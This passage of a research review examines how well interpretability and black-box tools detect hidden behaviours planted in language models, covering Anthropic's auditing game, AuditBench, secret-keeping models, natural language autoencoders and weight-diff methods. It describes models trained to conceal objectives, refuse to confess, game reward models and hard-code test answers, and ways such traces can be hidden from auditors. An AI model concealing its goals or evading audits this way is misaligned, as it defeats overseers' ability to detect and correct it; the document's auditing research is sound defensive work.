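The scores are also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 features averaged 0.094, and the scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise. The most reliable test, a version of probing that uses 113 datasets, averaged 0.800, and a difference of 0.008 would be enough.

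Even that test was poor at distinguishing the small variations that developers usually compare. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the four with confidence, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, a different SAE scored best in each of the three training runs. Many published improvements in SAE design could be differences of this kind.

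The synthetic part of the audit could not include two widely used tests, the language-model explanation score and causal editing, because they need features with natural-language meanings, which the synthetic features don't have.

### Concepts that people specify in advance

Researchers can also choose concepts themselves and test whether a method finds them in a real model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, builds a dictionary of features from concepts known to be relevant to a task, then uses it as a standard for SAEs. They tested GPT-2 on working out which of two people received something, where the relevant concepts include the two names and their order. The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task but controlled the model's answer less successfully than the human-specified features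 did. Makelov soon reported a better result in a second paper, in which, according to its title, SAEs match supervised features for steering on this task. The first result therefore partly reflected how those SAEs had been trained.

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, covers many more concepts, on two sizes of Gemma 2. It tests whether a method can tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't (detection), and whether it can make the model bring the concept into its answers (steering). SAEs were not competitive at either. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

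The SAE features may have scored poorly at detection partly because the benchmark picked each one by its label, which a language model had written. If a label is inaccurate, the test penalises the feature for failing to detect something it never represented. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best separated labelled examples, detection improved a good deal.

A broader defence is that SAEs are supposed to reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, which a benchmark with a list of concepts can't test. This is reasonable, but it narrows the case for SAEs considerably, because someone who already knows the concept and has examples of it should probably use a simpler method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view in March 2025, when it reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority.

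### Flaws the user doesn't know about

Adebayo and other colleagues had tested this harder case on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to the training images of one class and confirmed that the classifier had come to rely on it. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know what the signal was.

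They tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, measures of how much the classifier relies on a concept that the user names, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know what signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, like the blur. A user who suspects a text tag can check whether a saliency map highlights it. But a blurred background has no single place to highlight, and a user can't test for the concept "blur" without first thinking of it.

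The saliency maps also gave false positives, sometimes highlighting the signal in classifiers that didn't rely on it. Such a classifier provides a more demanding null test than one with random weights, because it has been trained properly and lacks only the flaw in question. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the classifier depended on it.

SAEs offer a list of features to read through, which might make them seem better suited to finding unknown flaws, and auditors have used them to look for planted behaviours. The SAEBench test closest to the 2022 experiment, spurious correlation removal, specifies the spurious attribute in advance, so it doesn't test whether SAEs can reveal a flaw that is not already known, which the earlier explanations failed to do. Chanin also found other faults in the test.

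## Can auditors find behaviour that was deliberately trained into a language model?

Auditors often can, but their success rate varies widely with how the behaviour was trained in and which tools they have. In the largest benchmark, an automated auditor that can only chat with the model identifies the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raises this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. Interpretability tools have also helped in some tests. But nearly all the models in these tests had a trained-in behaviour to find, so the results don't show how often the same tools would lead an auditor to report a behaviour that isn't there.

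### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour into a model, and investigators try to find out what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can mark the investigators' reports. It keeps the answer from the investigators for the same reason that analysts in a within-study comparison shouldn't know the benchmark.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which a "red team" planted a behaviour in a chatbot. Developers commonly train chatbots to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and the red team trained the chatbot to exploit them. It invented 52 mistakes for the game, including that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes.

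The red team first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 mistakes as real. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and not to reveal why it did so. The team intended to give the model a hidden objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

The model also exploited the remaining five mistakes, which served as a check, and new mistakes that the red team introduced only at test time. The documents list both putting chocolate in an omelette and asking for tips as things reward models score highly, and the two have nothing else in common, so this is good evidence of one general tendency rather than 47 separate habits. Some doubt remains about the model's objective, because the documents also described language models exploiting the mistakes. The model may have learned to act like those language models without aiming for a high score.

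Four teams then investigated with different levels of access to the model and its data, and one team had no training data. After a period of open investigation, the red team gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to say that the model exploited errors in reward models and list the errors.

Three teams succeeded, and the team without training data failed. The successful teams chatted with the model and recorded its odd behaviour, asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), wrote the opening words of its answers to get information it would otherwise withhold, and searched its activations with sparse autoencoders. The breakthrough came when they found the few training documents about reward-model errors. After that, a team could read the list of errors or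 ask the model for it.

Only four teams took part, so the one failure could reflect that team's luck or skill as well as its access, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The three successes are convincing detections, since nobody could guess 52 specific errors by chance. But no team investigated an ordinary model, so the game doesn't measure how often these teams would have wrongly reported a hidden objective in one.

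### What the sparse autoencoders added

The fastest team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the SAE features it activated, and found one that responded most strongly to text about reward-model errors. The feature seemed to give direct access to something the model was concealing.

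Anthropic then tried a simpler method, searching the training documents for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. This found the relevant documents equally well without access to the model's activations, because the sentence and those documents both discuss AI systems that misbehave.

The SAE did better when the auditor started from the behaviour, because it could link the behaviour to its cause and a search of the training data could not. Searching for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes that recipe represent reward-model errors, and Anthropic confirmed that these features helped cause the chocolate to appear by switching them on and off.

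Finding the behaviour still depended on access to the training data. Anthropic later repeated the auditing game with an automated auditor that did not have that data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with the earlier kind of interpretability tools.

### Three questions behind one success rate

A success rate combines how often a tool produces useful evidence with how often the investigator notices it. Suppose the output contains enough evidence for a share $e$ of models. Let $n$ be the investigator's chance of success when the evidence is there, and $g$ the chance of success without it, through ordinary conversation or a lucky guess. The overall rate is

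$$s = e\,n + (1-e)\,g.$$

If $g = 0.2$, a tool that supplies evidence for 80% of models gives $s = 0.44$ when the investigator succeeds with half of those models. A tool that supplies evidence for only 30% gives the same $s$ when the investigator succeeds with all of them. A better investigator would raise $s$ a lot with the first tool but very little with the second.

The rate also doesn't show whether the tool was worth using. If an auditor could reach 44% by asking the model a few well-chosen questions, access to its activations would have added nothing. Anthropic's document search provided this kind of comparison for one use of SAEs, and larger benchmarks have since made it routine.

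### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which made it practical to play the game more than 11,000 times. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, for a total of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. One makes the model praise everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treat other people normally, and another makes it subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

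The four versions of each behaviour come from two choices. The researchers planted the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then gave the model weaker or stronger training not to confess its behaviour when questioned. In the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confession, and conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger training reduced both rates to about 2% or less. All 56 models still showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

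The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the audited model and change that model's instructions, and in most runs it also gets one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it makes ten predictions. Another language model counts the run as a success if any of the ten describes the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
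|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three black-box tools, used one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, in batches | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

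In the batch versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. The techniques are the same as in the second row, so the improvement comes entirely from using them more systematically.

The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, did worse than the best black-box tools. They were SAEs, the logit lens (which shows what words a middle layer's activations already favour), activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations) and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. With the stronger training, the white-box tools averaged 3.5 points below chat for document-trained models and 3.8 points below for conversation-trained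 ones.

Conversation-trained models with the stronger training were the hardest to audit. Success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. By contrast, having models continue plain text in batches exposed 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups of document-trained models, presumably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them. Anthropic's model from the earlier game had the same weakness, and wrote about reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs when given no prompt.

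### How fair is the comparison with white-box tools?

AuditBench is a fair test of the tools its authors built, but weaker evidence of what white-box access can do. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools report on 50 fixed, generic prompts, and the agent can't run them on its own conversations. If it notices a strange answer, it can't look up which features were active when the model wrote it. Yet the clearest advantage of SAEs in Anthropic's game came from looking at features while the model was doing something odd.

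Other choices may favour the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against confession, which may partly explain why white-box tools did better on models with that training. Their main example of SAEs helping comes from one of these 12. The model was subtly sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features about regulation to guide it. It did so in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of two batch black-box tools.

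A tool's results also depend heavily on how it is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests another honesty-steering tool on the document-trained models. With this tool, the agent found about 83% to 91% of the behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% with AuditBench's own honesty-steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The higher figures are close to the best black-box results, so AuditBench doesn't establish that black-box methods are better in general.

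Each overall rate comes from 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours, and the tools help with different behaviours. The agent recognised undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri reports, compared with 17 with chat alone. It recognised that a model was withholding information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs with the reports, compared with 60 with chat alone. A different set of behaviours could therefore reverse small differences between the tools' overall rates.

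### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, a language model saw only a tool's output and made ten predictions. In another, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

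Agents may hardly use a tool they are given. The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it one prompt at a time. With this version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviours that the batch version reliably exposed.

A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agents pursued these leads.

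Finally, an agent can see good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. The Petri reports described this pattern, but the agent called it sycophancy.

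Part of the gap may come from how the evidence was judged. A judge who already knows that a model opposes AI regulation will naturally treat features about "AI governance" as a strong clue. But the SAE test used a single prompt that asked an AI assistant about its goal, and ordinary Llama might well activate similar features on that prompt. The judge should also assess output from models without the behaviour, to show how much of this evidence reflects the training. A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when it came out, should close the rest of the gap.

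### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) included a control of this kind in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information without revealing it. One family gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another follows instructions written in Base64, a code that writes text as letters and digits. The third tailors its advice to a man or to a woman but denies knowing the user's gender.

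To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the information. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt. A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without the output of a tool.

For SAEs, the researchers had to choose which features to show the auditor. They scored each feature $f$ by

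$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is its average activation on the chosen words and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general text. A feature for women with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores about 13.8. A feature for questions with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 3.5.

On ordinary prompts, SAEs and the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues then took the same readings from the original model, which had no secret. Those readings didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, so the useful signal had come from the model trained to keep the secret. The exception was Base64, which the original model could already partly decode.

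When the auditor asked about the secret directly, white-box tools still helped with gender and Base64, but black-box methods did better. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time in both settings by writing the start of the model's answer or by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. No method worked well for the secret word. Direct questions put white-box tools at a disadvantage because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of the secret.

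The black-box results depend on knowing the answer in advance. For the gender models, the researchers tried ten openings on separate validation questions and used the best one in the main test. In validation, it succeeded 88.0% of the time, while the other nine ranged from 44.6% to 70.7%, and guessing gives 50%. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no validation questions with known answers, and might well pick an opening that does little better than guessing. The white-box tools had a similar advantage, because the researchers chose some of the layers to read by checking which worked best.

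An earlier draft made white-box methods look much better at finding the secret word. Almost all the training examples for that draft's models involved the secret, which left an unnatural bias towards it in their activations. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. Comparing the models with the original could not have revealed the problem, because the original had no such training. A better check is to read the activations while the secret-keeping model discusses something irrelevant, such as the weather. If the secret word still appears, the tool may be detecting a residue of the training rather than the model's use of its secret.

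### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a newer way of reading activations. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training minimises the average of

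$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The finished NLAs reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance.

This objective does not require the explanation to be true. In one case, the model was completing a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, and the NLA's explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. An auditor can check such claims about the text but not claims about what the model is "thinking", so Anthropic's auditors look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

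Anthropic tested NLAs on the model with the hidden reward-model objective, again without giving the auditor the training data. The auditor's success rate rose from below 3% to between 12% and 15%. The researchers had trained the NLAs only on general text, so the NLAs could not have learned about the objective from the model's training documents. This is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can help in an auditing game, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

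A common objection is that a method of this kind may just reconstruct the text the model is reading. Models trained to have a secret word offer a partial test, because the word never appears in their conversations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, without retraining, to twelve such models, and the secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. But an NLA could still guess the word from hints in the text. To rule this out, a researcher should check how often the NLA names the word when the model from before the secret-word training reads the same hints.

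A more capable model that reads only the text may also make the activations unnecessary. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age, historical period or native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it saw natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations of its own activations than when it saw the text. Claude Opus 4.8, with only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B with the text. An auditor who wants to know about the writer could therefore ask Claude Opus 4.8, while the NLA is useful for finding out what Qwen3-8B itself has inferred.

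Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations reveal why a model gave a wrong answer, specifically whether it had followed a misleading hint. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing cite earlier work in which several white-box methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. Longer training also made some explanations less useful. They referred to plausible intermediate steps in mathematics problems less often, even though the NLA was still getting better at rebuilding activations. A developer who judged the NLA by reconstruction alone would have trained it past the best point for that task.

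### Control arms

These experiments suggest which comparisons an auditing test should include.

| Question | Comparison | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool's output contain the signal? | Use the same tool, prompts and judge on a matched model without the behaviour | If the judge finds as much "evidence" there, the output contains no real signal |
| Does the investigator notice the signal? | Mark the most relevant output for the same investigator | If success rises sharply, the investigator was missing good evidence |
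| Would a cheaper method do as well? | Give the same investigator the same time with chat, document search or a black-box tool | If success is no lower, the white-box tool added nothing on these models |

The simpler method needs as much care as the one being tested. AuditBench's black-box tools looked useless until the researchers added a helper model, and its honesty steering looked harmful until someone built another version of it.

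A matched model should have had the same kind of training as the one with the behaviour. If the model with the behaviour is compared with the original model, a tool can tell the two apart just by detecting the extra training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five suitable pairs. In one, the model with the hidden behaviour fails to warn users of obvious dangers, but only when its instructions indicate that nobody will review its answers. Its partner received similar training but always gives the warning.

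Ten black-box attacks produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in both models of each pair. Without the second model for comparison, a researcher might have counted every bad answer from the first as a successful detection.

Kane and colleagues could tell the models in each pair apart by training both on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour, while updating only a small, random part of their weights. A model that already had the hidden behaviour learned to show it more readily. With 5% of the weights updated, four of the five models with hidden behaviours showed their own behaviour nearly as strongly as after unrestricted training, but this was not true of the behaviours hidden in the other models. But the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour before running this test, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

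### Counting false alarms

AuditBench's scoring ignores wrong predictions. An agent that had read the published list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time without examining any model. It would succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, a higher rate than any tool in the benchmark achieved. Nothing suggests that this happened, but because it is possible, the success rate should be reported with the number of wrong predictions.

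For each behaviour $b$, a benchmark should report both

$$P(\text{report names } b \mid b \text{ present}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{report names } b \mid b \text{ absent}).$$

AuditBench's existing runs could provide a first estimate of how often the agent wrongly predicts flattery. Four of its models were trained to flatter and 52 were not, so researchers can compare how often the agent predicts flattery in each group. An agent that always predicted flattery would have a rate of 100% in both groups.

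Tests still need truly clean models, because an auditor's most important error is to report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The auditor must also be allowed to report that it found nothing, since an agent that has to make ten predictions will raise ten false alarms about a clean model, whatever its tools show. The tests need many clean models, because an auditor that raises no false alarms on 20 of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

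Some apparent false alarms are real faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for such faults. In the one suspected fault they could reproduce, some models didn't stop at the end of their answers and went on to invent the user's reply. They traced this to a mistake in the training data for the stronger form of training against confession, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. None of the other suspected faults appeared in even 1% of about 17,000 new samples. A tester should therefore look for the reported behaviour in new samples from the model before counting a report as a false alarm.

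## Do results on planted behaviour carry over to behaviour that arose by itself?

Nobody has yet shown that results on planted behaviour carry over to behaviour that arose by itself. How often a tool finds a planted behaviour depends heavily on how researchers planted it, even among models that show the behaviour about equally often. Some common planting methods leave traces that broad training mostly doesn't, which makes tools look better than they are. Other methods damage the model or make the behaviour unusually hard to read, which can make tools look worse.

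Economists would call this a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result from one population holds in another. Here the two populations are models with planted behaviour and models whose faults developed during ordinary training. Suppose that models come in several types $z$, and that the tool succeeds on a share $r(z)$ of each type. Then

$$
s_{\text{planted}} = \sum_z p(z)\, r(z), \qquad s_{\text{natural}} = \sum_z q(z)\, r(z),
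$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the shares of each type among planted and natural cases. Say the tool succeeds 90% of the time when training has left an obvious trace and 20% of the time when it hasn't. If 90% of planted models have the trace but only 10% of natural cases do, the tool will find 83% of planted behaviours and 27% of natural ones.

Researchers who knew $r(z)$ and $q(z)$ could correct for this by reweighting the planted results, but only if there is overlap, meaning that every type of natural behaviour also occurs among the planted ones. If every planted model has the trace, the tests don't measure how well the tool works without it. The correction also assumes that planted and natural behaviours of the same type are equally hard to find, which nobody can check without natural cases.

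### Traces of the training data

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. If all of that data is about baking cakes, the model can reduce its errors by becoming more likely to write about cakes in every context, including unrelated ones.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this effect in 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six were hiding a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of random web text. At each of the first five positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in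 a middle layer:

$$
\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{planted}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\big).
$$

They then translated this average into words. They also added a multiple of it to the planted model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. When they added it to a model with false beliefs about cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model started writing about a cake-baking method.

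An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each model had been trained on. Another language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Roughly the right subject (grade 2 or more) | Much of the detail (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

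These results would be excellent for an auditing tool if natural faults left similar traces. But Minder and colleagues found few or no traces in models given broad chat training. Training a model to specialise in one field left weaker but partly detectable traces.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When the researchers replaced the planted model's activations along the direction $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the planted documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

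Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one ordinary document for every ten planted ones. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. In one of the three models, however, mixing also instilled the false facts less firmly, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted behaviour itself was weaker.

Some tools can still find a planted behaviour when the planted text is mixed with ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output scores instead of their activations, and it did better than the earlier method at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part planted text.

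### One direction in the weights

A related group of methods compares the weights themselves. Any weight matrix's change during fine-tuning can be written as a sum of simple parts,

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{planted}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots,
$$

where each part detects one pattern $v_i$ and responds by writing in one direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest part of each matrix's change and discards the rest. An investigator then reads how this reduced model answers questions that invite it to confess.

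*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that GPT-5 identified the planted behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts on AuditBench models trained on documents, but in only 18% to 38% on those trained on conversations. The weight changes were often highly concentrated in a few directions. One measure of this is the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the weight difference. It equals 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole change, and singular values of 10, 3 and 1 would give 1.1. In the document-trained example that the post examines, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

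The proposed explanation is that the strongest direction holds the planted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession, so discarding the weaker ones leaves a model that will admit to the behaviour. The post calls this speculative. If it is right, the result may be partly due to how Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, because they trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate sets of weight changes and then added them together. A natural fault and the habit of hiding it would probably develop together.

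The document-trained models had also seen thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour in training, which they could reproduce when questioned. A model with a fault that arose by itself would usually have seen none.

The method did much worse on the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which exploits dozens of errors in reward models. The investigator identified none of the 52 errors with one direction per matrix. With three directions, it identified three errors and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

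Other training can spread its changes much more widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two 32-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The ten strongest directions in the difference between the models at each layer explained only 10% to 19% of the variance. The contrast is rough because the paper compares two trained models with each other, not a trained model with its starting point.

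A dominant direction doesn't prove that a behaviour was planted, though. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary safety training also changed activations most along the strongest directions. The paper also describes an easy way to hide a concentrated change. Reordering the units inside an MLP, along with their connecting weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes $\Delta W$ large in every direction.

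All of these comparisons need an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour but is otherwise similar. Developers usually have one if the behaviour appeared late in training, but they may not if it appeared in the first months.

### When planting makes a behaviour harder to find

Some planted models could be easier to audit than others because they show the planted behaviour more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points.

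Large differences remained between the seven methods of planting the habit. One put the habit into the data for a stage of the developer's original training in which the model learns to prefer one answer over another. The resulting models were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering.

Szablewski and colleagues also distilled the planted models, training fresh "student" models on their answers. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in the planted models, but only 16.3% of the time in the students, possibly because the students learned from another model's normal answers and never saw the oddly written planting data. Nobody knows whether natural faults are more like those of the students or those of the planted models, so either figure could be misleading.

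Mixing the data used to plant a habit with an equal amount of ordinary data did not reliably make the habit harder to read. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The order of the training methods, from easiest to hardest to read, also changed with the habit, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the one habit tested.

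Planting can also harm a model in ways that make it harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the models released with *Pando*, the benchmark of hidden decision rules. On average, these models retained 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for how natural its written reasoning looked. One had learned to answer "yes" or "no" so thoroughly that it gave no reason even when asked for one.

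Wang and colleagues retrained the models to follow the same rules with less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, which reads words from a middle layer, improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most, so damage may have lowered its earlier scores, although a correlation can't establish this. In a second set of models with planted medical biases, the pattern depended on the bias. Among models with a racial bias, a similar tool revealed more about those that had kept more of their medical accuracy. Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less about those that had kept more of their chat quality.

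Sometimes the planted behaviour isn't the most noticeable change. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent compared Gemma 2 9B with a version that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to assume that the user is a woman. The agent reported that the trained version gave shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI in conversations about safety. Several of these differences held up when the researchers checked them, but none was the planted assumption.

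Google DeepMind attributes this to the planted model rather than the agent. That is fair for scoring, because a benchmark that counts only the intended behaviour as correct would mark other true findings as errors. But the agent still missed the assumption about users, and a report on formatting would not have satisfied a company looking for hidden behaviour.

### Why deception is hard to label

Strategic deception, the behaviour that safety researchers most want to detect, is also one of the hardest to plant with confidence. It means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have suitable examples.

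A false statement doesn't show that a model is deceiving strategically, because it might be a reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but those answers probably aren't an attempt to make Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to change the information the model has about its listener and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

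A harder case is a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this or just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

The model may also be role-playing. In one honesty benchmark, it plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and expression, which suggests it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A similar doubt applies to AuditBench, because its models learned their behaviours while playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

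Prompts can also change what a model believes. A Gemini model told in its prompt that it is Qwen may not be lying when it calls itself Qwen.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove these problems. Researchers can train a model on documents that make a false claim, but they then have to test whether the model believes it, just as they would with any other model. If they also train it to deny the belief, they lose the easiest way to check. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as an assumption about the user's gender that changes the model's advice on clothes.

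Another option is to label deception using the model's written reasoning, which in current models sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive. But this labels all unstated deception "honest", and a detector can score well just by recognising text about deceiving people.

Wrong labels can make a worse detector rank above a better one. Suppose researchers label 100 answers as strategic deception, but 30 of them are reflexes. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag only the other 70, while a cruder detector that responded to any false statement would flag all 100 and appear better. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that detectors tested on simple cases work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that these detectors will fail.

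### Fitting the benchmark

Public benchmarks introduce a further bias, because researchers keep and publish the tools that do well on them. Suppose twenty tools would each find half of all planted behaviours in the long run. If researchers test them all on the same 14 behaviours, the best tool will typically find 10 or 11 by luck. On 14 new behaviours, it would find 7 on average.

Testing on new models corrects for this kind of luck, but it may not show whether a tool depends on something all the models share. If researchers plant the new behaviours in the same way as the old ones, a tool that relies on traces of invented documents will pass again. Economists had this problem when the pairing of Dehejia and Wahba's trainees with the CPS men became a standard benchmark, although other samples from the same programme were harder.

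A benchmark can favour a tool without any cheating, as AuditBench does with the weight-difference method. The post that introduces the method acknowledges that AuditBench suits it particularly well because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. When the researchers tried the method on a model with many planted habits, using a single direction failed. They then increased the number of directions, so even that test was not fully independent.

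### Behaviour that nobody planted

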